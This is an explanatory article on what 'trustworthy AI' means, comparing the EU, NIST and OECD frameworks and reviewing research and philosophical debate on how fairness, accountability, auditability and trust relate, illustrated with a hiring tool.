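# Trustworthy AI: how fairness, accountability, auditability and trust are related

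## What does "trustworthy AI" bundle together?

Trustworthy AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence with a set of desirable qualities, such as safety, fairness and openness to inspection. It became a common phrase in policy after April 2019, when an expert group advising the European Commission put it in the title of its ethics guidelines. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have since drawn up their own lists of these qualities, which overlap but differ.

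People who say they want an AI tool to be trustworthy may be asking for quite different things. For example, an employer might use software to score two thousand job applications, with a recruiter reading the top fifty. The recruiter wants the scores to predict who will do the job well, and to stay the same if she runs the batch again. An applicant who came 400th wants to know why, and whether she would have come higher if she were ten years younger. The employer's lawyer wants to know whether the tool turns down women more often than men and, if it does, whether the employer or the vendor is responsible. A regulator wants records of which version of the software ran in March and who approved it. The vendor wants everyone to feel comfortable with the product.

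Fixed definitions clear up some of the confusion. Trust is an attitude in which someone expects another party to do something and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. Trustworthiness means deserving trust for a given purpose, whether or not anyone gives it. Fairness is the absence of unjustified disadvantage to people or groups, though in technical work the word usually means one chosen statistical comparison between groups. Accountability means that someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Auditability refers to the features of a system and its organisation, such as records and access, that make an audit possible.

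Trust is different from trustworthiness, because applicants may trust a bad ranking tool or distrust a good one. Being auditable is also different from being audited. If a vendor keeps complete logs and would open them to an examiner, its product is auditable even if no examiner ever comes.

### The European guidelines

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and the social environment around it. A system needs all three. For example, a hiring tool could be lawful and reliable but still treat applicants in a way that most people would consider unethical. The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write the guidelines, along with policy and investment recommendations. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recounts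 this in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's first draft of the guidelines, in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments.

The group derived its more detailed demands from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results. From these it arrived at seven requirements:

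- oversight by people, and respect for their agency
- safety and technical robustness
- privacy, along with the governance of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and non-discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

Several of these requirements are themselves bundles. The group put accuracy, reproducibility, security and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong under robustness and safety, and future generations and "other living beings" under well-being. Fairness is both a principle and a requirement, and the requirement goes well beyond statistics. Developers should also make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those affected throughout the system's life.

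The group placed auditability inside accountability instead of making it one of the seven requirements. Auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" and matters most in critical applications. Accountability also covers redress for people whom a system harms. Further parts of the requirement, reprinted by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of data research, cover protection for whistle-blowers, NGOs and trade unions that report concerns, and a methodical way of handling conflicts between requirements. In July 2020, after a pilot, the group turned the guidelines into a checklist, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Its accountability part has two headings, auditability and risk management. Developers and deployers fill in the checklist about their own systems, with no outside review required,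 so a completed one is evidence of what a company believes or wishes to report.

The guidelines are voluntary. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, cites the seven requirements as non-binding principles and sets its own legal duties.

### The American framework and the OECD principles

The closest American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The framework is voluntary. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed; explainable and interpretable; and accountable and transparent.

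Both lists happen to have seven items, but they are arranged differently. The European list places its requirements side by side. NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base under the other characteristics because it considers this one necessary for trustworthiness. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. For example, a hiring tool that ranked applicants by lottery would protect their privacy and give every group the same chance, but no employer should rely on it to find good staff. NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside all the others because it thinks this characteristic affects each of them, since outsiders can hardly tell whether a system has the other characteristics without information about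 it.

NIST's account of fairness also differs from the statistical sense of the word. In NIST's view, a system can manage harmful bias without being fair, for example if its predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but people with disabilities can't use it. NIST says bias can occur in institutions and society, in data and algorithms, or in the way people interpret a system's output, and that all three kinds can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

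NIST does not list auditability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The word "audit" appears once in the chapter, under explainability, where NIST says that explainable systems lend themselves to more thorough "documentation, audit, and governance". NIST therefore presents audit as a side benefit of explainability, while the European list includes it as a means of holding people to account.

The American list of what makes AI trustworthy depends partly on who holds office, and it may change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's statement above the framework's text. NIST confirms on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising version 1.0, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a companion profile on trustworthy AI in critical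 infrastructure. The White House's instruction does not mention fairness, but NIST's 2023 definition of fairness includes the phrase "concerns for equality and equity", which is probably the wording most likely to change.

Even the term "artificial intelligence" is changing in US federal usage. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead, except in statutes. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI for now, so it covers the same systems. NIST's general page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

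The third list comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. Its council adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019, a few weeks after the European guidelines appeared, and revised it in 2023 and 2024. It is not legally binding, but it has travelled: the G20 took its own AI principles from it, and 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by the time of the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024). There are five principles:

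- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which takes in fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

None of the five mentions audit. Under accountability, however, the OECD asks those who build and run AI systems to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". This covers a good part of auditability but not access, since the principle does not specify who may examine the records. The OECD moved this passage into the accountability principle only in 2024, judging that it fitted best there. The European group had mentioned traceability under transparency.

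Every list includes fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and some form of robustness, safety and security, though not always under separate headings. Only some lists include human oversight and the well-being of society.

| Quality | EU guidelines | NIST framework | OECD principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | Characteristic, with harmful bias managed | Inside the principle on human rights and democratic values |
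| Accountability | Requirement | Characteristic, joined to transparency | Principle |
| Transparency and explainability | One requirement | Split over two characteristics | One principle |
| Privacy | Requirement, with data governance | Characteristic | Inside the principle on human rights and democratic values |
| Robustness, safety, security | One requirement | Spread over three characteristics | One principle |
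| Human agency and oversight | Requirement | Not a characteristic | Inside the principle on human rights and democratic values |
| Social and environmental well-being | Requirement | Not a characteristic | Principle |
| Auditability | Inside accountability | Not a characteristic; "audit" appears under explainability | Not named; traceability is inside accountability |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, treats auditability and accountability separately. Its framework for examiners on banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026) lists "Documentation & Auditability" and "Governance & Accountability" as separate components, with internal audit as another. Treating records as a separate matter makes sense for an agency whose staff examine banks.

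### Models, organisations and the public

The rows of the table describe different kinds of thing. Robustness is mostly a property of a model or the software around it. An engineer with a copy of the hiring tool can test it by submitting the same application twice, or rewording it slightly, and checking whether the score changes. Accountability, by contrast, is a duty of an organisation. The engineer could not learn from that copy who at the employer must answer a rejected applicant, or what happens to the vendor if the answer is bad. NIST partly acknowledges this difference when it says that accountability and transparency, more than the other characteristics, also concern processes outside the system.

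Fairness depends on both the system and the context in which it is used. Anyone can compare the scores of men and women in the output, but whether a difference is justified depends on the job, the law and what the recruiter does with the ranking. Privacy also depends on both the system and the company, since a model can leak personal data and a company can collect data it should not have collected.

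The lists also include public trust, though more as a goal than as an item. The OECD describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI and says that its recommendation aims to foster trust. NIST expects that managing risks will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". This is a prediction about how people will react, and it could be wrong even if a system had every other property on the list. For example, applicants may never trust an excellent tool if it comes from a company they despise.

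Each kind needs different evidence. Tests can show a lot about a model. Understanding an organisation requires documents, interviews and some knowledge of who can sanction whom, while understanding the public requires asking people or observing what they do. The word "trustworthy" hides these differences, which is one reason some critics object to applying it to AI systems at all.

### How policymakers and researchers use the words

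In *Trust Issues*, presented at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the vocabulary of governments with that of scientists. They marked up by hand every term related to trustworthiness in ten national policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the scientific literature, they merged six databases and removed duplicates, leaving about 184 million documents. A classifier trained to recognise AI papers picked out 2.3 million published from 2010 to 2021. Of these, 322,209 had a title or abstract containing at least one word from a list adapted from NIST's characteristics. The researchers then read the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each of thirteen terms, 650 in all.

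Six terms appeared in the policy documents of all five countries: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The scientific papers mostly used different terms, the most common being reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias. In 2021 reliability appeared in 14,812 papers and accountability in only 276, although accountability was among the most frequent terms in the policy documents. Only 12 per cent of the papers mentioned more than one term, so technical researchers mostly study these topics one at a time.

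The fifty-to-one ratio probably overstates the gap in attention, because authors use "reliable" to recommend their own methods ("our method produces reliable results") and don't use "accountable" that way. About a third of the reliability papers that Toney-Wails and colleagues read were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the papers on "bias" used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination, for instance in "weights and biases", the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The security papers included some on food security. The corpus also stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, and includes only work in English.

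The hand reading's finding about accountability is harder to dismiss. Most papers that mentioned accountability studied the concept or argued for its importance, whereas papers on the other terms usually proposed or tested a method. This is consistent with accountability being a property of organisations rather than models. Computer scientists can make a model more robust and publish the result, but they can't make a company answerable by changing its code. The technical literature has therefore contributed few tools for the quality that governments stress most.

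The governments' definitions also varied. Australia, Canada and Japan tied accountability to a human who can intervene when a system causes harm. The British data protection regulator wanted organisations to document processes and results to an "auditable standard". Only Canada and the United Kingdom specified which official is accountable for a system used by a government agency. Four of the countries mentioned discrimination when discussing fairness, and only Japan listed protected categories such as age, gender and race. Canada relied on procedural fairness, an established idea in its administrative law that gives people the right to an impartial decision without undue delay, the right to respond and the right to hear the reasons.

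Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that these differences are nuances within a broad agreement, and that governments and researchers could overcome them. This seems right for most of the vocabulary, but it arguably understates the disagreement about fairness. Suppose that the employer promptly gives every rejected applicant reasons and hears every complaint, but the tool ranks people over fifty lower for no good reason. This meets much of the Canadian test but fails the Japanese one. An examiner who had to report whether the tool was "fair" would need to know which document's definition to use.

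A newer review finds similar disorder among scholars who specialise in the subject. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, March 2026) searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of FAccT and of AIES, a sister conference on AI, ethics and society. It found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that went beyond discussing the need for it, for example by defining or measuring it.

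Transparency was the most common quality in these papers, appearing in 21 of the 43, followed by accountability and explainability with 12 each. Reliability and safety appeared in three each. The order was close to the reverse in AI research at large, so ethics specialists and engineers have each neglected the qualities the other group emphasizes. Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the definitions into seven themes, among them transparency, technical robustness, ethics, and the human habit of treating machines as social partners. Benchmarks, auditing and compliance formed a separate theme, with four papers. Some of the themes conflict. An opaque model with an excellent record can be trustworthy if trustworthiness comes from good performance, but not if it comes from being able to see how the system works.

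Their most serious criticism is that the field conflates two kinds of measurement and has little theory of how they are related. Some studies in the corpus measured what people feel or do, using questionnaires or observing whether people follow a system's advice, while others measured what the system can do. The researchers' motives may contribute to the problem. Trust partly motivated 24 of the 43 papers, often because the researchers wanted to increase users' trust in a system. Researchers with that aim can succeed by making people more confident, whether or not the system has improved.

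Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit verification or validation in 34 of the 43 papers they reviewed, meaning no attempt to confirm with objective evidence that a system has the quality being measured, either on examination or under real conditions of use. They had selected papers that put trustworthiness into practice in some way, so purely philosophical essays don't explain the lack of checks. Of the nine papers that included a check, five relied on surveys, and the reviewers describe all nine as work done in controlled settings.

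## Is "trustworthy" the right word for an AI system?

Most of the papers in that review included no check on whether a system was trustworthy. Some philosophers think no check could establish this, because the word applies only to people and perhaps to groups of people. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European guidelines, wrote in a German newspaper in 2019 that trustworthy AI was "conceptual nonsense". Other critics don't object to the idea of trusting machines, but think the term has grown too broad to guide anyone, or that European lawmakers have given it the wrong meaning.

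### Trust and reliance

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces Metzinger's objection to a distinction between reliance and trust that philosophers drew long before anyone applied it to AI. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work, as people do with seat belts and central heating, and requires no view about its motives. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people who trust also count on the other party's goodwill, so they can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed. One of her examples was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

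Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. This explains why not relying on someone is often not distrust. A recruiter who doesn't rely on the office cleaner to read job applications doesn't distrust him, because he never took on that job. Hawley's account also seems to rule out trusting or distrusting software, because a hiring tool has made no commitments to anyone, even if its vendor has committed to making it ignore applicants' ages.

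*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) clearly states, but rejects, the objection that AI systems cannot be trustworthy. According to this objection, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it, and AI systems have none of these. Asking whether an AI system is trustworthy therefore makes no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. The objection does not imply that AI systems are untrustworthy in the way a swindler is.

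Freiman considers Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) perhaps the most thorough version of the argument. Ryan tested AI against three kinds of theory of trust. If trust requires goodwill, AI fails because it does not care that someone is counting on it. If trust requires a moral commitment, AI fails because it cannot be morally responsible for what it does. If trust requires only a calculation that the other party will probably do what is expected, AI passes, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance. He therefore wants people in AI ethics to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

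Joanna Bryson gave a more practical argument in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018). She thinks trust holds between peers, which people and AI systems are not. She also thinks nobody needs to trust a system if the people behind it can be made to answer for it. When a self-driving car crashes, the company that built it has to answer for the crash, and Bryson sees no reason to treat other software differently. Companies are also complicated and act with some autonomy, yet many keep records of who did what and why.

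Bryson's point about accountability applies better to current systems than the arguments about goodwill do. Many of the philosophers were thinking of systems built for a single task, such as reading medical scans. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), for example, limits its conclusion to narrow AI, which cannot respond to a person's trust as an animal or an institution might. A current chatbot can acknowledge that a user depends on it and adjust its answers, which at least resembles such a response, but it still cannot pay compensation or lose a licence.

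Freiman worries that people who call an AI system trustworthy may start to treat it as a moral agent and blame it when things go wrong. The system cannot bear that blame, and meanwhile the people who designed, deployed, maintained and audited it may escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. For example, an employer might tell a rejected applicant that "the system" had decided, without mentioning the people who bought it and set it up. The danger is plausible, but Freiman derives it from the concept of trust and gives no case in which the word "trustworthy" had this effect. He also thinks that correcting everyone who uses the word would waste effort, and notes that the United States, China and the European Union had all built on it by 2021.

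### Ways of trusting a machine

Zanotti and colleagues reply that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is meant to let people ask for more than good performance, which "reliable AI" would not do. They point out that only one of the seven European requirements concerns performance.

Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. In tests, some of these systems have matched or beaten doctors, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. An engineer could call such a system unreliable for patients with dark skin without mentioning trust, so the example is a weaker argument against "reliable" than it looks. Their other examples are better, because the software could be equally accurate for everyone and still leave patients with no explanation of a diagnosis and no one responsible for a mistake.

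Zanotti and colleagues propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI, to avoid the charge that calling AI trustworthy is nonsense. Both notions add an ethical element to reliability, and both give some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. They differ only in the ethical element, which may be goodwill or a sense of obligation in a person, but in an AI system consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Zanotti and colleagues would not extend the second notion to lifts or thermostats, because AI systems act more independently, are harder to understand and increasingly make important decisions.

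This use of the word is coherent, but it answers Metzinger partly by stipulating a definition. A critic could accept every demand that Zanotti and colleagues make and still prefer to call the result "reliable, fair and transparent". They also only partly answer the worry about responsibility. They argue that extending "reliable" to cover ethics would carry the same danger, since engineers might then treat moral questions as design problems. That may be true, but it does not show that "trustworthy" avoids the danger.

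Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues more directly that people can trust objects, although most philosophers assume that the trusted party must have some kind of mind. Nguyen describes another form of trust, in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope no longer thinks about whether it will hold. Someone who trusts an online calendar goes to whatever events it shows. Zanotti and colleagues report a similar account of trust in medicine from Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor trusts an AI system when she is willing to rely on it without gathering more information about what it can do.

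Nguyen's account fits how people behave. A recruiter who spot-checks every batch of scores is relying on the hiring tool. After a year without surprises, she may stop checking and read only the top fifty applications, and "trust" is the ordinary word for her new attitude. The account explains how she can trust the tool, but not whether she should. It also makes Freiman's worry more pressing, because a person who has stopped asking questions is less able to notice who is responsible for a mistake.

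Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if only agents can be trusted, then only agents can be distrusted, which critics of the word tend to overlook. On Hawley's account, for instance, an applicant who thinks a hiring tool is rigged against her cannot distrust the tool, because it has no commitments to break. She can distrust the vendor, but she may not know who the vendor is.

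Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, help separate two disputes that get mixed up in this debate. The first is about what could justify believing a system's output. Some writers say people need to see how the system works. Others, including Durán in earlier work, defend computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output can deserve belief if the algorithm meets certain reliability conditions, even if nobody can understand how it works. The second dispute is about what Durán and Pozzi call the "extra factor", which is whatever trust involves beyond reliance. Most of the quarrel over "conceptual nonsense" concerns this extra factor. Someone who thinks a machine can never betray anyone still needs to know whether to believe its assessment of a patient's skin.

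### A word for everything good

Even if it makes sense to call an AI system "trustworthy", the word is of little use if people mean different things by it. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) examined how "trust" and "trustworthy" are used in about 100 distinct AI ethics guidelines, drawn from five earlier surveys and supplemented with newer documents. The guidelines linked trustworthiness to transparency, safety, accountability, human oversight and privacy, but also to economic growth, women's economic empowerment and the good of humanity. No single principle was linked to trustworthiness in all of them. They also differed on whose trust mattered. Companies tended to write about customers, while guidelines on health care sometimes mentioned doctors.

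Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" is turning into an umbrella term for everything people consider good. She compares the result to a mythical "land of plenty", where everything is available at any time and nothing conflicts. A developer who cannot satisfy two of the principles at once gets no help from the term in choosing between them, and may pick whichever is cheaper. A user who hears that the product is trustworthy cannot tell which principles the developer applied.

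Reinhardt also thinks most of the guidelines misdescribe trust. They present it as a good thing that will lead people to adopt AI, and few warn that people can trust AI too much. A human voice, for example, makes an assistant easier to trust but gives users no evidence of whether it deserves trust. Like NIST, the guidelines also tend to assume that people will trust a trustworthy product. Many recommend transparency as a way to build trust, but someone who fully understood a system would have less need to trust it. Reinhardt suggests that society may need institutionalised distrust more than trust, in the form of binding standards and mandatory audits and monitoring.

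The term's breadth is useful in politics, however, because countries that could never agree on a test for discrimination can agree that AI should be trustworthy and then negotiate what this requires. Many countries have endorsed the OECD's principles, for example. The term also brings together people who would otherwise work separately. Digital Watch's *Trustworthy AI in Public Services* (2026) summarises a May 2026 policy session at which speakers used the term to discuss democratic control and citizens' ability to contest decisions about benefits. An OECD post connected with the India AI Impact Summit uses the same term to introduce a plan for open-source tools that help people examine AI systems.

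People can agree on a word without noticing that they disagree about its meaning. The five governments that Toney-Wails and colleagues compared, for instance, shared terms but did not always define them the same way. To avoid such hidden disagreements, Isaac, in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, asks the parties to spell out their concepts at the start and not to assume that they share any.

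Reinhardt's objection is therefore decisive against using "trustworthy" as a criterion, but much weaker against using it as a heading. "Health" is a similarly broad word that works well in the name of a ministry, but a laboratory testing blood has to measure something more specific. Likewise, an auditor deciding whether a hiring tool is trustworthy needs narrower questions, such as how often it rejects qualified women compared with qualified men.

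Reinhardt also warns that calls for trust can take the place of strict law. Metzinger went further, calling trustworthy AI a marketing narrative invented by industry. The European Union's experience only partly supports them. Its voluntary guidelines led to a binding AI Act. But as Perugini explains in *Europe’s regulatory double bind*, lawmakers amended the Act in the summer of 2026, so its rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, did not take effect that August as planned.

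### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Turning the European guidelines into law required a definite test of trustworthiness, and some critics think the European Commission chose the wrong one. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treats "trustworthy" as though it meant "of acceptable risk".

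They reach this conclusion by reading several parts of the proposal together. To ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", the Commission wanted high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before being sold or used. Those requirements depend heavily on whether risks are acceptable. The proposal bans some uses of AI because their risks are "unacceptable", and it requires any risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". So a system counts as trustworthy once someone has judged its remaining risks to be acceptable.

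Laux and colleagues object first to who makes this judgement. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on values, and the proposal leaves most of these decisions to developers, who have a product to sell. It defines roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but not for the people a system makes decisions about. The applicant who came 400th would have no say in whether the risk of ranking her wrongly was acceptable.

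Laux and colleagues also object to the timing of conformity assessments, which give a yes or no before a product goes on sale. They think trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through repeated checks, communication and accountability. These must cover the institutions that use a system as well as the system itself. A hiring tool might pass its assessment in January and become untrustworthy in June because the employer has started using it for jobs it was never built for.

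Finally, they think the Commission has oversimplified how trust and risk are related. In research on other technologies, people who trust the institutions that manage a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but researchers don't know whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If trust comes first, the public must trust the Act before it can make AI's risks acceptable to them. If acceptance comes first, trust depends on which risks citizens accept, and they may disagree with the experts about that.

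The Commission's reasons were largely economic. In a 2020 white paper it called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", and it expected regulation to give citizens the confidence to use the technology. The stated purpose of the final Act still includes "promoting the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Lawmakers cannot order people to trust a product, but they can require companies to make products that deserve trust and hope that people will then trust them. Laux and colleagues agree that signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option for regulators who want to create initial trust, but they doubt that the Act will be enough.

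To test this, Laux and colleagues reviewed research on citizens' trust in public institutions' use of AI. They searched two large databases in April 2022, found 541 papers and kept 71. Of these, 38 were mainly normative, arguing about what ought to make AI trustworthy, and 33 were mainly empirical. They then looked closely at the 13 normative and nine empirical papers that treated citizens' trust in institutions as the outcome to be explained.

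The normative papers mostly favoured public accountability and participation, which fits poorly with leaving judgements to developers. The empirical results varied with the setting. People gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from human experts in one study, but trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones in another. The Act's risk categories evidently do not match what people are willing to trust. Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste, although the 2021 proposal for the Act would not have classed either use as high-risk.

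Some findings suggest trust could be manipulated. In a Japanese study of care plans for people who need nursing, more respondents trusted a plan made with AI when they were told a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that this assurance could raise trust even if the human had almost no influence on the result.

None of the nine empirical studies had participants from the European Union, and Laux and colleagues say that the results do not generalise. This is too little evidence to show that the Act will fail to create trust there. Their conceptual criticism is stronger and does not depend on these studies. An acceptable level of risk may be necessary for a system to deserve trust, but it is not sufficient.

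The Commission could reply that product law always needs a threshold. Regulators who approve lifts accept some level of risk, because no lift is perfectly safe. This is a good defence of the assessment but not of the label "trustworthy". If the Commission used "compliant" for systems that pass the assessment, much of the conceptual objection would disappear, but the dispute about who judges the risks would remain.

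Later authors disagree about how much the final Act has to do with trust. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis notes that the EU's regulatory framework never defines trust. Its reasoning is that AI is trustworthy because the EU regulates it, which he finds slightly circular. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting any explicit goal for human trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, which focuses on digital health, reads the Act more favorably, as an attempt to create conditions that connect a person's decision to trust with how the trusted party responds.

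### Trust in the people behind the system

The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data, objects to the label for a different reason. In a blog post, a member of its staff calls the European guidelines' principles sound but complains that the phrase "trustworthy AI" draws attention to the tool, while the surrounding system of oversight and accountability "becomes a bullet point". By his count, six of the seven requirements depend at least partly on that system and only two, robustness and transparency, depend on technical performance, with transparency counted in both groups.

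He points out that nobody speaks of a "trustworthy plane". The aviation industry says "airworthy", which means safe and legally compliant, and passengers trust pilot training, safety law and the oversight of aircraft design. Regulators similarly rely on one another. Other countries' regulators had generally accepted planes that the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified, but after the Boeing 737 MAX scandal, agencies around the world asked to certify that plane themselves.

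The comparison with aviation also supports using "trustworthy" for AI, because "airworthy" is itself a label for a plane. That label did not replace the institutions of aviation safety, and it is meaningful only because those institutions back it. The danger is adopting a label for AI before similar institutions exist. An official might then treat "trustworthy" as a reason not to ask whether a public service should use the tool at all.

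Both sides largely agree that trust in an AI system ultimately depends on people. Bryson wants people to hold humans to account instead of trusting AI. Zanotti and colleagues defend trust in AI, but the features they think make it deserve trust, such as human oversight and representative training data, depend on human decisions. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, also extend the word to machines, but they treat trustworthiness as a property of a whole network in which people play a fundamental part. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, find that public trust in systems that produce text and images depends on politicians, the media, universities and governments.

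Nguyen's climber is the hardest case to fit, since she trusts a rope. But she has probably never tested one to breaking point, and she can stop thinking about whether it will hold partly because manufacturers and testers have done that testing for her. Similarly, the recruiter who says she trusts the hiring tool has probably never seen its code or test results. Her trust rests on the vendor, the employer that bought the tool and anyone who has examined it. A rejected applicant could hold these same parties responsible.

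## How do fairness, accountability, auditability and trust depend on one another?

The recruiter who trusts her hiring tool depends on the people who built, bought and examined it. Fairness, accountability and auditability can each give her a reason for that trust, but in different ways, because they are different kinds of thing. Fairness is a property of outcomes, such as the share of qualified women who reach the top fifty. Accountability is a relation between people, such as an employer and a court. Auditability is a precondition for examining a system, and trust is an attitude.

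An engineer can therefore produce some of these directly but not others. She can adjust the tool until it treats men and women more alike, and she can add a log of every score, but she can't program an applicant to trust it. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, compares how computer science, sociology, philosophy and law use the word "trust". It argues that trust cannot be reduced to a single property of a system, because it also depends on users, developers, laws and social expectations. Its section on philosophy sides with the critics who prefer the term "reliable AI", and it reserves "trust" for the people behind a system. It adds that people who trust someone also expect that person to explain or justify their conduct if questioned, so on this view trust involves an expectation of accountability.

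### What accountability requires

The standard account of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) calls accountability a "golden concept" that "no one can be against" and notes that people use the word for anything from openness to good behaviour. He proposes a narrower meaning so that researchers can check whether an official or organisation is accountable. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

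The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a manager or a journalist. Suppose the applicant who came 400th sues the employer for age discrimination. The employer is the actor and the court is the forum. The employer gives an account of how it chose and used the tool, the court questions that account and reaches a judgement, and the employer may have to pay compensation.

Each part of the definition excludes something that people often call accountability. The actor must be under some obligation, so a vendor that discloses only what suits it is not accountable. The actor must also give the account to a particular forum. Bovens considers transparency an important prerequisite, but publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Finally, the actor must face possible consequences, which can be informal, such as bad publicity. These need not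 follow every time, so a court that clears the employer has still held it to account.

Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. Many national audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot make anyone adopt them. Parliament has to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency. Similarly, an auditor of a hiring tool may be able to report that it discriminates but unable to stop anyone from using it.

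Large organisations add two difficulties, which Bovens calls the problems of "many hands" and "many eyes". The problem of many hands is that several people contribute to a ranking. The vendor's developers trained the model, a manager chose which jobs to use it for, and the recruiter decided to read only fifty applications. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. The last option is the fairest but requires the most evidence. The problem of many eyes is that the employer answers to several forums with different standards. A court may ask whether the ranking was lawful, while a professional body asks whether the recruiter did her job competently.

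Recent work on AI mostly keeps this structure and adds a standard for the forum to apply. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that accountability requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, requires an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reports a "minimal consensus" among scholars that accountability means answering to another party for past actions.

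*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) adds a final stage in which the developer updates the system. Kun reasons that people need protection from harmful decisions, and that punishing past conduct is only a means to that end. Bovens also thinks accountability can affect future conduct, since organisations that expect criticism may change their policies to avoid it.

### From records to reasons for trust

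Auditability can lead to trust through a chain of steps, each of which depends on different people:

1. The vendor and the employer keep adequate records and give an examiner access to them.
2. An examiner carries out an audit against stated criteria.
3. The examiner reports a finding.
4. The finding reaches a forum that can act on it.
5. The vendor or employer corrects what was wrong, or keeps doing what was right because it would otherwise face consequences.
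6. Recruiters and applicants learn about this and have a reason to trust the people behind the tool.

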